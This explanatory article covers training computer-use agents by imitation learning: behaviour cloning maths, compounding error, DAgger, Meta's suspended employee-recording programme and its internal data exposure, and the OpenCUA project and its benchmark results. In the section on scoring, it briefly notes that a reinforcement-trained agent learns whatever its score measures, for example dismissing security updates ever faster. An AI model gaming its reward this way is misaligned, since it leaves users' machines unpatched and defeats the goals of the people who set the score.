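# Training AI agents on records of what people do

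## How a record of human behaviour becomes training data for an agent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as clicking, typing, running code or steering a car, as well as producing text. One way to build an agent is to record people doing a task and train a model to do what they did, which is called imitation learning. Researchers have tried it with racing games, robot arms and cars, and companies now try it with office work. Meta, for example, records its employees' keystrokes and screens to train agents. Such records show what people do, which differs more often than one might expect from what anyone would want an agent to do.

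An office worker books a meeting room for Thursday at two. She opens the calendar, clicks on Thursday, types "budget review", opens the list of rooms, scrolls past two that are too small, clicks on the next one and presses Save. Recording software on her laptop stores a screenshot before each action, then the action itself (where she clicked or which keys she pressed) with a time stamp. The resulting file is a behaviour log. The part that covers this booking is a trajectory, which alternates between observations (the screenshots) and actions until the invitation goes out.

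A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a computer-use agent, which operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, the policy is a large neural network. It takes in the current screenshot, usually with an instruction and the earlier steps, and outputs probabilities for the next click or keystroke. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents for desktop software, uses this set-up and adds an automatic check of whether the computer ends up in the right state. A log of ordinary office work has no such check. It also lacks instructions, because a worker who books a room doesn't first type "book a room for Thursday".

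### Copying the log

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use a log. It treats each screenshot as an exercise and the worker's next action as the solution, and it adjusts the policy until the policy gives those solutions high probability:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{(o,\,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

$D$ is the log, a collection of pairs $(o, a)$, where $o$ is the observation (what was on the screen) and $a$ is the action the person took next. $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training can change. The logarithm heavily penalises the policy for giving the person's action a very low probability. If the policy gave the action a probability of 0.9, the pair adds about −0.1 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the pair adds about −4.6. Language models learn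 to write from the same objective, with the text so far as the observation and the next fragment of a word as the action. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats text prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

The formula does not take into account whether an action was good. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) derive it from the aim of matching the policy that a human teacher has in mind, which requires a sum over the actions the teacher *meant* to show. Nobody has a data set of those intended actions, so practitioners use the recorded ones instead, including slips and bad habits.

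Suppose a laptop displays a notice that a security update is ready, and the user can install it or dismiss the notice. Of 100 users in the log, 70 dismiss the notice and 30 install the update, and the screen looks the same in all 100 cases. If the policy dismisses the notice with probability $p$, the objective is $70\log p + 30\log(1-p)$, which is largest where $70/p = 30/(1-p)$, that is, at $p = 0.7$. The cloned policy therefore dismisses the notice 70% of the time, matching the proportion of users who did.

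Designers often run a policy by always taking its most likely action instead of sampling actions according to their probabilities. If 30 of 100 people would patch their laptops, this produces an agent that dismisses every update and leaves all 100 laptops unpatched. Taking the most common action works well when most people act correctly and their errors vary. Sagheb and Losey point out that an earlier method built on this idea falls short when most of the data is not expert behaviour.

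Suppose a technician inspects the machines a month later and, based on the outcomes, scores each install 1 and each dismissal 0.2. If we multiply each term of the sum by its score, the dismissals count for 70 × 0.2 = 14 and the installs for 30. The trained policy now installs with probability 30/44, about 0.68, and always installs if it takes the most likely action. (Installs become the majority whenever a dismissal scores less than 3/7 as much as an install.) *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives the general rule that, with positive scores, training aims at a policy proportional to frequency in the data times score. A score of zero has the same effect as deleting the example. Sagheb and Losey show that several published methods use this same weighted sum with different weights, some estimating how valuable the action was and others how skilled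 the person was.

However, the scores had to come from outside the log, and weighting can only change how much each recorded action counts. If the best response was to schedule the update for six o'clock and none of the 100 users did so, no weighting will help, because there is no example to weight. Sagheb and Losey's method partly avoids this problem by allowing the policy to settle on actions near the demonstrated ones. That makes sense for the velocity of a robot arm, where a slightly different number means a slightly different motion. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators are trying to convey the same task, whereas people who click away a pop-up are not trying to teach anything.

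### Small errors on long tasks

Responding to a notice takes one click, but an office task can take dozens. Suppose a policy picks the right action 98% of the time at every step, and a single wrong action makes the task fail. A 50-step task then succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate rises to 61%, and a 95% success rate requires 99.9% accuracy per step.

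This arithmetic overstates the risk of failure in one way, since people and agents can often undo a wrong click. But it also understates the risk, because the 98% applies only to screens like those in the log. After a wrong click, the agent may face a screen that nobody in the log ever produced. The worker who booked the room never opened the wrong person's calendar, for example, so the log doesn't show how to close it. The agent's accuracy on such a screen may be far below 98%. This problem is called distribution shift: the agent meets situations that the log doesn't cover, often because of its own earlier mistakes. When one mistake makes the next more likely, researchers call it compounding error.

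Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate on situations from the log, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step carry a penalty of at most 1. The policy's total penalty then exceeds the person's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. This is because at each of the $T$ steps the policy has a chance $\epsilon$ of making a mistake that takes it outside the situations in the log, and it may then get all the remaining steps wrong, of which there are at most $T$. For 50 steps and a 2% error rate the bound is 50, so the policy may get every step wrong. A policy that recovered immediately from each mistake would make one mistake on average.

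Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that on some problems the total error of a cloned policy grows with the square of the length of the task. One of their tests illustrates the mechanism. A person steered in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and a policy learned from the images and the joystick positions. More laps of data did not improve the policy, because the person drove well and each new lap looked much like the last, so the data included little about getting back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program supplied the demonstrations, the cloned Mario kept getting stuck right up against obstacles, because the program always jumped from further away.

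Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains a policy on the person's log and then lets the policy drive. The person says what they would have done in each situation the policy reached. These answers are added to the log, the policy is retrained on everything, and the process repeats. On the kart track, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after fifteen. In theory, the extra loss now grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, times a factor for how much loss one mistake causes somebody who plays well from then on. If even an expert cannot repair the mistake (the email has gone out, the file is gone), that factor can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

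*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compared DAgger with cloning on the same number of labels, to test whether DAgger wins merely by collecting more. With 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, the cloned policy scored 66.7% on the test scenes. With the same number of labels on situations that the learning policy had reached, the DAgger policy scored 87.8%. More than quadrupling the teacher's data only brought cloning up to 78.8%. This is good evidence that what matters most is which situations the data covers.

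Agents built on language models have the same problem. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) found that these agents stray further from the situations in expert trajectories as a task goes on. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation* found that the failures of screen agents cluster early and recur. The agent stops before the task is complete, repeats a click that has no effect, searches for a menu item that does not exist, or opens the wrong dialog. Training on a mix of the original expert data and successful continuations from such off-track states raised three models' scores from the low 30s to over 50% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

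In both of these papers, a model supplied the corrections instead of a person. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also used a model as the teacher. Training with a larger coding model raised a small one to 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which was 3.6 points above the best rival training method. Using a model is understandable, because DAgger with people needs somebody on call to label thousands of odd situations. A company that has recorded its staff at their ordinary work has the log but nobody on call to do this labelling.

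How bad is plain cloning, then, for those who have only the log? Possibly much less bad than $T^2$ suggests. Ross and Bagnell start from a given error rate per step. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra started instead from the number of recorded trajectories, and compared the policy with the person over whole trajectories. As Rohatgi and colleagues summarise the result, if the network is able to represent the person's policy exactly, and training uses the logarithmic objective above, the shortfall depends on how many trajectories there are and does not grow with their length. Roughly speaking, a longer task offers more chances to slip, but each recording of it also contains more examples. (This needs one network to handle all the steps, so that what it learns at one step carries over to others.)

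The same analysis casts doubt on DAgger. Li and Zhang (2024) report in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that it implies no interactive method beats cloning in general when labelling effort is measured in whole trajectories. They prove that when effort is measured in single labelled situations, asking about the states the learner reaches does beat cloning, as long as mistakes are easy to recover from and answering on request does not take too much more effort than recording an action. On several simulated control tasks, their method matched or beat cloning with half the labels.

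It is doubtful that a network trained on behaviour logs can represent the person's policy. The worker may have skipped a room because a colleague told her in the corridor that its projector was broken, and no network can recover that rule from screenshots. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when the network cannot represent the person's policy, error again grows with length, and no change to a step-by-step objective prevents this. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions such as steering, error can grow exponentially with length, even in systems that look benign and for simple, smooth policies, whereas with discrete actions such as keystrokes the growth is at most polynomial.

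### Scoring and inferring

The log can provide rewards as well as examples to copy. A reward is a number that scores an action or an outcome. It could depend on whether the worker keeps her booking or cancels it a minute later, or whether a programmer keeps a suggested line or deletes it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the training process adjusts its policy to earn higher rewards.

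Li and colleagues express both cloning and reinforcement learning as a weighted sum of $\log \pi(a \mid o)$. In cloning, the situations and actions come from the expert, and every weight is 1. In reinforcement learning, both come from the agent's own attempts, and the weight is the action's advantage, or how much better it turned out than the policy's average. An agent trained this way can find actions that nobody in the log took, such as scheduling the update for six o'clock. It can also unlearn habits. In the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a screen agent's task success by more than 7% and corrected repeated errors. The drawbacks are that a long task may yield only one score, at the end, and that the agent gets better at whatever the score measures. If the score measures how quickly the notice goes away, the agent will learn to dismiss updates even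 faster than the 70 users did.

The remaining use of the log is as evidence of what a person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all kinds of behaviour, even switching a robot off, as roughly rational choices from which one can infer the person's goal. On this reading, the 70 people who dismissed the update may have been busy, and an agent could install it overnight instead of copying the dismissals. The inference can easily go wrong, because the same click is consistent with many goals and many mistaken beliefs. A user who wrongly thinks the update takes an hour will dismiss it however much she cares about security. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows, in simulations where the rule behind the choices is known, that one can sometimes infer a goal from choices based on false beliefs.

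Weights, rewards and inferred goals all reflect somebody's view of a good outcome, so a description of "desired behaviour" needs to specify who desires it. The user wants to finish her slides. Her employer wants every laptop patched by tonight, the agent's designer may want as few complaints as possible, and the law may require the employer to protect the customer data on her laptop. The technician who scored a dismissal at 0.2 was working for the employer. If the users had done the scoring, they might well have given a dismissal five minutes before a presentation a 1, the same as an install, and the policy would again dismiss seven updates in ten.

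## Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes and screens

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record what they did, so that it could train computer-use agents on the recordings. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. In June Meta discovered that everyone in the company could access the recordings, and suspended the programme.

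The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta announced it in an internal channel of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's models. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that employees could help just by doing their daily work. Like the log of the worker who booked a meeting room, MCI's log therefore had screens and actions, but no instructions and no check on whether the work was any good.

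The tool ran only in applications and websites on an approved list, which had more than 200 entries when Paul and Sterling asked about it for Reuters in May. *Meta Monitors Staff Activity Across Major Sites to Train AI* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report on internal messages, mentions Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, the code-hosting site GitHub, the chat service Slack, Atlassian (which makes project-tracking software) and Meta's own platforms. For a time the list also included the rival chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Neowin's *Backlash forces Meta to scale back employee keystroke tracking plans* adds Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VSCode and Metamate, Meta's internal assistant. The list probably covers most of an engineer's or manager's working day.

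The programme was mandatory for most staff, as Rollet and Dixit (2026) report in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes*. Meta did not install it in Europe because of privacy law and worker protections there.

### Dropdown menus and "really smart people"

Meta said it made the recordings because AI models were clumsy with ordinary software. The models did well at research and coding but lacked "some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to the internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). A spokesperson told Roytburg that to build agents that do everyday tasks on computers, Meta needed "real examples of how people actually use them".

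That is a reasonable thing to want, because the web holds a great deal of text but very little record of the clicks and keystrokes that went into writing it. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, said in 2024 that there was "no pool of really valuable agent data", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. He was then chief executive of Scale AI, which produces training data. Agents are also clumsy, as the failures of the desktop agents described earlier show.

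Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different reason at a company meeting on 30 April. "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things," he told employees, in a recording quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. He went on to argue that the average intelligence of Meta's staff was "significantly higher" than that of the contractors whom a company could hire to produce such data. The labour-focused outlet More Perfect Union published the audio in May. (Meta had not publicly confirmed that it was authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs*.)

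The announcement was about the motor skills of using software, whereas Zuckerberg was talking about expert judgement. Suppose an engineer changes a bug report's priority from "low" to "urgent". The motor skill is opening the menu and clicking the right entry, which almost anyone who has used a computer can demonstrate. The judgement is deciding that the bug is urgent, which requires understanding the report, the product and what will break if nobody fixes the bug soon.

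If Meta wants the motor skill, it doesn't need recordings of its own engineers. Hourly contractors can open a dropdown menu just as well, and their recordings come with an assigned task, so a reviewer can check whether they completed it. Meta had good access to contractors through Scale AI, which built its business on data from them and in which Meta bought a 49% stake for $14.3 billion in June 2025. Staff recordings add variety, because people at work use software in ways that nobody would think to assign. They also show people making and undoing mistakes, which provides some examples of recovery, although an agent may make different mistakes.

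If Meta wants to capture employees' judgement, Zuckerberg's argument is stronger, because better decisions in the log should lead to a better cloned agent. But intelligent people don't always make good decisions, and a very clever engineer may still dismiss every security update. The reasons for a decision are also often missing from the screen, like the broken projector that the office worker heard about in the corridor. OpenAI has tried another way to capture professional skill. Roytburg mentions reports from January 2026 that it was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs. Those files show good finished work, but not the steps that led to it.

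The choice between the two aims also affects privacy. An agent learning to operate a menu needs to see where the menu is and what its entries are, so Meta could blur most of the bug report without much loss. An agent learning which priority to choose has to read the report. Meta said publicly that it wanted the first kind of learning. Its spokesperson Dave Arnold told Paul and Sterling that MCI's focus was on how people interact with computers and not on the content of their screens. But Zuckerberg's argument for recording smart people only works if the content matters, because it is hard to see how Meta could have learned its engineers' judgement from recordings while disregarding what they were judging.

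None of this establishes whether such recordings make agents better at either thing. The open research project OpenCUA offers better evidence than Meta, because Meta has not explained how it used its data.

### Objections

Employees first asked whether they could refuse. According to Platformer, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Employees also asked about their health and financial information, since the tool could observe Gmail. Bosworth answered that Gmail was an approved context and that anyone with concerns might do best not to check personal email at work. When they asked whether anyone had reviewed the project for privacy, he said it had completed a review of "the usual kind".

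Business Standard reports that employees feared the tool would capture sensitive information, including passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Bosworth's advice about personal email doesn't help much with these. Employees type passwords at work, and a foreign employee may well have to handle visa papers on a company laptop because the company is the sponsor.

Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and that it would use the data only for training, not in performance reviews. Bosworth told employees that the programme was "tightly controlled" and used the same storage systems and access controls as other sensitive data at Meta. In a question-and-answer document, Meta wrote that it would "dissociate" the data from information identifying the employee.

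Dissociation protects people less than it may seem to, because taking an employee's name off a file does not remove it from the emails in the screenshots. Dissociation also had a drawback for employees, since Meta said it would then be unable to look up or delete any one person's data.

Some people in the recordings worked outside the United States or had no recorder on their own computers. In the same document, Meta acknowledged that the tool would capture emails and direct messages sent to US staff, wherever the sender was. Arnold said that Meta had notified employees in other countries that US colleagues they might email or chat with had the tool. The notified employees could avoid being recorded only by not writing to those colleagues. Platformer reports that employees also worried about the personal information of Meta's users, which some employees see in their work.

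In May one employee examined MCI's log files with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted the results internally. As Paul and Sterling describe her analysis, Meta had attached MCI to its existing data-security software. This gave the tool access to code changes, the web addresses people visited, whatever they copied and pasted, and the times their computers went to sleep and woke up. MCI then stored this information unencrypted, less securely than the original software did. The employee thought the data would support "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". An agent trained on it would learn which dropdown to click, what to select there and what to do next.

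Arnold called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her claims. The post later disappeared, and Meta would not say whether it had removed it. Outsiders cannot easily judge the dispute, but other employees replicated the analysis, which gives it some support. Her description of what the data could teach is also close to what Zuckerberg had told staff he wanted.

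Some employees found that MCI used up their monthly home internet quota within days, which also suggests that it collected a great deal of data. Keystrokes alone could not do that. Someone who types 40 words a minute for eight hours without a break produces about 115,000 characters, which is only a few megabytes even with a time stamp on each one. Mouse movements add more, but far too little to explain the usage. Most of the traffic was probably images of screens, unless the software had a fault. Arnold declined to say how much data the tool was collecting.

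In the same week that employees learned of MCI, Meta confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Bosworth had also described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Some employees therefore feared that they were training their replacements.

MCI is very unlikely to have caused these layoffs, since it had only just started recording. Zuckerberg attributed them to the cost of AI and declined to rule out more, according to *CEO Zuckerberg Admits Meta Cut Jobs To Fund AI Push* (Allwork.Space, 2026). The fear about later job cuts is harder to dismiss, because if the agents work as Bosworth described, Meta will need fewer people for the recorded tasks, or will need them for something else. The Meta engineer whose widely shared note called the recording exploitation had a more immediate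 objection, that the company was taking training data from their screen without consent.

### The petition and the 30-minute pause

Employees organised a petition to stop the programme, warning of "the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure". It had more than 1,500 signatures by 3 June, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). WIRED put the number at more than 1,600 on 22 June, and Business Standard at more than 1,800 on 15 September. The last figure is a little over 2% of the roughly 80,000 people Meta employed before the layoffs. The share is small, but many of the others worked outside the United States and had no recorder on their laptops, and signing a protest against one's employer during layoffs takes courage.

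On 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told employees in a memo that they could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. He said his team would also make the software use less data and battery power, and that the team remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch". Employees could ask for a permanent exclusion, but Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) describes the opt-outs as limited ones for staff who handle sensitive work.

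Pausing is useful when an employee knows beforehand that something private is coming, such as scheduling a personal appointment, the example WIRED gives. It is much less useful when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about an illness, because the message is already on the screen by the time the employee thinks of pausing. The colleague cannot pause the recording of the recipient's screen. Because recording remained the default, employees who forgot about the button were still recorded.

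The concession deprived Meta of little useful data, at least if it wanted examples of people using menus and shortcuts. A recording of half an hour on a doctor's website would show few ways of using dropdown menus that were missing from the rest of the day's recordings. The employees behind the petition were not satisfied, and demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

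### The exposed recordings

The breach that the petition had warned about happened less than three weeks later. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026) includes Kasriel's account of it. Meta discovered on Thursday 18 June that employees could access the recordings, and engineers deployed a patch within four hours. The patch did not work, and on Monday 22 June an engineer warned in an internal security notice that the databases were still open to everyone at the company.

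According to the notice, the exposed employee data was spread over 45,000 tables in Hive, a system for storing and searching very large data sets. WIRED and Reuters both saw internal documents that list the tables' contents as "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations", and data about people and their performance. The prompts are presumably what employees had typed into AI assistants. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most severe) to 5 (least severe).

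Some coverage added tax and medical records to the list, but the evidence for that is weaker and comes from an employee's comment on the incident report. *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026), a Reuters text published by Allwork.Space, quotes the employee as writing, "I have accessed both personal tax and medical information through my work computer," and adding that thousands of others had done the same. This is a good reason to think that the tool could have recorded such documents, but the employee did not claim to have found any in the tables.

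The same employee recalled a promise that Meta would use the data only "after aggressive filtering". A company can filter recordings before it stores them or before it trains on them. If it filters only before training, the model may never be trained on a private conversation, but the conversation is still stored in a database. The exposed tables contained private conversations, which suggests that Meta's filter either ran after storage or missed them. A trained model might reveal very little about any one employee, but the raw log reveals a great deal, and somebody has to keep it safe for as long as it exists.

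Bosworth told employees that the cause was misconfigured access control lists, which determine who can open which data. He conceded that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review, so the review had required tighter access than the engineers set up. The access was still wrong for at least four days after Meta first noticed the problem, and Meta kept recording during that time. A source told Reuters that the tool was still running on Monday afternoon, and a spokesperson said it would take time to switch it off for everyone.

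Meta announced the suspension that Monday, telling the press before its staff, as WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* points out. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that the company had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Meta had not finished investigating, since Bosworth wrote the same day that it still needed to "track down every data access and understand it". Meta repeated Clayton's statement in the same words on 30 June, in a reply to the news agency AFP that appears in The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). An employee whom Rollet and Dixit quote also saw no sign of malicious access, but was "incensed" that Meta had not locked the data down as it had promised.

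### After the suspension

Kasriel said that Meta would turn MCI back on only when it was confident in its data protection. He also said that the company had already "gathered sufficient data to assess the long-term value of the tool". This makes it sound as if the first two months were a trial to find out whether such recordings were worth having, although Meta had defended the programme as necessary for its models.

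Bosworth told a company meeting on 2 July that a review of the incident had indicated that no employee data was included in AI training, and that the programme would be opt-in if Meta restarted it. Zuckerberg admitted at the same meeting that agent development had not accelerated over the previous four months as Meta had expected. Aaj TV's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the meeting.

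In mid-September, MCI was still suspended, but Meta had not cancelled it. The company again indicated that participation would be optional if MCI resumed. According to Business Standard, Meta had not explained how it had used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

That is hard to reconcile with what Bosworth said in July. He may have meant only the data involved in the incident, or Meta may not have wanted to repeat in public what he had told employees in private. If he meant all the recordings, Meta collected about two months of its employees' work and trained nothing on it, which would fit with Kasriel's remark about assessing the tool. The July statement is the best available evidence on whether Meta trained on the recordings, but it is a remark from an internal meeting about a security review and does not rule out that Meta will train on them later.

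An opt-in programme would remove the objection that employees had no choice, but not the objection on behalf of the people who write to them. It would probably still give Meta enough examples of people using dropdown menus, since even a few hundred volunteers would use them many times in a month. It would capture the judgement of "really smart people" only if they volunteered, and the employees who understood the log files well enough to analyse them may be among the last to sign up.

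## OpenCUA, an agent trained on recorded desktop work

Like Meta, the OpenCUA project recorded people using desktop software in order to train computer-use agents, but it has published its methods and results. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of the process. The team, from the University of Hong Kong, the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and three North American universities, released its recorder, code and models, along with a large part of the data.

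### From raw events to steps

The recorder, AgentNet Tool, runs in the background on a person's own computer. It saves a video of the screen, every mouse and keyboard signal, and the accessibility tree, which is the description of buttons, labels and text fields that software provides for screen readers. It has to log the keyboard because the video doesn't show which keys the person pressed. After finishing a task, the person reviews and edits the recording and writes down the goal, which gives the recording an instruction that a log of ordinary office work lacks.

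A typical task produces thousands of raw events, far too many to train on, so the software merges them into fewer actions. If the worker who booked a meeting room had used this recorder, typing "budget review" would have produced 26 events, a press and a release for each of 13 characters, and the software would have merged them into one action that writes the text. The software keeps only the start and end of a pointer movement and treats the movement as part of the click that follows. It also combines turns of the scroll wheel in one direction into a single scroll, and Ctrl and C pressed together into a single shortcut. After merging, the average task has 18.6 steps, and roughly 60% of the actions are clicks.

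The software must then pair each action with a frame from the screen recording. AgentNet Tool goes back to the moment before the mouse began to move and takes the last visibly different frame before that. In the frame just before a click, the pointer is already on the button, so a policy trained on such frames could predict nearly every click by finding the pointer, without learning anything about the task. It would then fail in use, because the pointer stays wherever the agent's last action left it. The tool also adds a final frame with the action "terminate", so that the agent can learn when to stop.

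### Reasoning that no annotator wrote

When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on about 27,000 trajectories of screenshots and actions, it completed only 4.4% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. They concluded that the data needed reasons as well as actions. This makes sense, because a screenshot and a click don't show what the person was trying to do.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the reasons for the recorded actions. For each step, Claude received the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the person's action. If the action was a click, a red marker showed its location, and Claude also received an enlarged image of that spot. Claude then wrote a description of the screen, reasoning that reviews progress and plans ahead, and a one-line statement of the action. The agent trains on a mixture of formats, some with only the one-line statement and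 some with more. In use, it writes the reasoning and the one-line statement before it acts.

This reasoning is Claude's guess about why a person took an action, made after it was given the action. The broken projector that made the office worker skip a room doesn't appear on the screen, so Claude would give a different reason, based on what does appear there. The invented reason may be a good rule, perhaps even better than the person's own. But the trained agent is then partly a copy of Claude, which affects how much credit the human recordings deserve.

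Claude also compares the screenshots before and after each action to judge whether the action was correct and necessary. If it was wrong or redundant, Claude explains why, and training skips the step by giving it a weight of zero in the weighted sum described earlier. The step still appears in the history of the steps that follow. If an annotator opens the wrong menu, closes it and opens the right one, the agent learns to close the wrong menu, with reasoning that mentions the mistake, but not to open it.

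Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, which contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their data includes some of the screens people reach after a mistake, where agents trained to imitate people tend to fail.

A step counts as correct if it serves the goal the annotator wrote down. Dismissing a security update to keep working on a spreadsheet would probably pass this check, even though an employer might object.

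### The annotators and their consent

The public data set, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks, about 12,000 from Windows and 5,000 each from macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The larger OpenCUA models were trained on more tasks than this, because Moonshot AI, which annotated the Ubuntu tasks, released only some of them.

In total, 634 people submitted recordings for checking: 173 students, 167 workers from four annotation companies and 294 people from Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks. The Prolific workers were the largest group but contributed only about 5% of the accepted recordings. All annotators worked part-time. Recording took six months and cost about $20,000, which is about 90 cents a task, or roughly $9 an hour at the reported speed of ten tasks an hour. Adding the written reasoning brought the total cost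 to about $32,000.

Annotators chose tasks involving a list of about 200 applications and websites, with YouTube tutorials for ideas. The project asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. Wang and colleagues concede that annotators may not know the most effective way to do a task, such as using shortcuts or writing a script. Zuckerberg had made a similar complaint about contractors when he argued for recording Meta's own staff. By an AI model's estimate, about 13% of the tasks in AgentNet involve professional knowledge, so the dataset provides little evidence about whether recordings can teach an agent expert judgement.

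Every annotator signed a consent form, which explained that the tool would collect screen recordings, actions and system information, and prohibited recording anything private or sensitive. The data stayed on annotators' computers until they had a chance to review it and uploaded it themselves. Project members then reviewed each task by hand, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o checked it for private data and rated its sensitivity. The project rejected tasks that contained private information. GPT-4o sometimes raised false alarms, for instance when a password field was visible but empty, and human reviewers corrected these.

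This is much better protection than Meta's employees had, mainly because annotators could inspect a recording before anyone else saw it. The protection is still incomplete, because reviewers and an outside company's model have to examine private data to find it.

Wang and colleagues note that the consent process also biases the data by leaving out people who understood the risks and declined, a bias they accept in order to collect data responsibly. Unlike people recorded in a workplace log, the annotators knew they were demonstrating something. Someone who has chosen a task and knows that a reviewer will watch is less likely to put off a chore or answer a message halfway through. AgentNet is therefore cleaner than Meta's log must have been, but it is weaker evidence about how people normally behave at work.

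### What the agents could do

OSWorld originally had 369 tasks, such as filling the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the value above. Each task starts from a prepared computer, and a script checks the result. The group that leads OpenCUA also maintains OSWorld. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the group repaired faulty tasks in July 2025. The repaired version is called OSWorld-Verified, and it has no tasks in common with AgentNet.

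The largest agent, OpenCUA-72B, completed 45.0% of the tasks within 100 steps, averaged over three runs. The general-purpose model it started from completed 5.0%. The smaller OpenCUA-32B completed 34.8%, up from 3.9% for the model it started from. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% at the time.

The 32B model's figure better reflects what the human recordings contributed, because the 72B model also trained on 8,000 trajectories in which OpenAI's o3 did the tasks itself, helped by a model that locates items on the screen. But even the 32B model trained on more than the recordings, including Claude's reasoning, exercises in locating buttons, and general text and images.

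A model with 7 billion parameters scored 9.8% on OSWorld after training on 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories, and 18.5% after training on 20,000 more, of which 17,000 came from Windows and macOS. Its success rate slightly less than doubled with almost four times the data, but the result is still encouraging for anyone who wants to collect recordings, because OSWorld runs on Ubuntu and most of the added data came from other systems.

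The written reasoning had a large effect too. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on 17,000 trajectories, once with a shorter kind of reasoning from earlier work and once with their own kind, which includes reflection on past errors. The model scored 11.5% with the shorter kind and 15.3% with theirs. Training only on reasoning plus action, instead of mixing the three formats, lowered the score from 18.5% to 13.1%. In use, the agent did slightly worse if it also described the whole screen first, apparently because the description included irrelevant items. Showing it three recent screenshots instead of one helped substantially, but increasing the number to five added little.

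Plain copying reached 4.4% and the full method reached 18.5% with about the same number of trajectories. Better processing thus made the recordings several times more useful. Reasoning accounts for only part of the difference, because the full method also mixed in other data.

Scoring an agent against a recording is hard because the same task often has several good solutions. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) gives the example of finding an email by searching or by browsing the inbox. If the annotator browsed and the agent searches, the agent's action is acceptable but doesn't match the recording. For a separate test, Wang and colleagues therefore took 100 recorded tasks and listed by hand several acceptable actions for each step. OpenCUA-32B chose an acceptable action 79.1% of the time.

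The agents were also inconsistent. A 7B agent solved about 20% of the tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs from nearly identical starting points, which differed in details such as the system date. The agent sometimes failed to click Save, repeated useless clicks, or misjudged whether it had finished. Other failures came from a lack of software knowledge, as when it filled blank cells one at a time instead of using the bulk-fill feature. More recordings would fix this only if the annotators knew the feature.

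These figures are all from 2025, and newer agents have far surpassed them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. A system that wraps extra software around a model reached 90.2%. Steel.dev, which also counts results that companies report in their launch material, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first.

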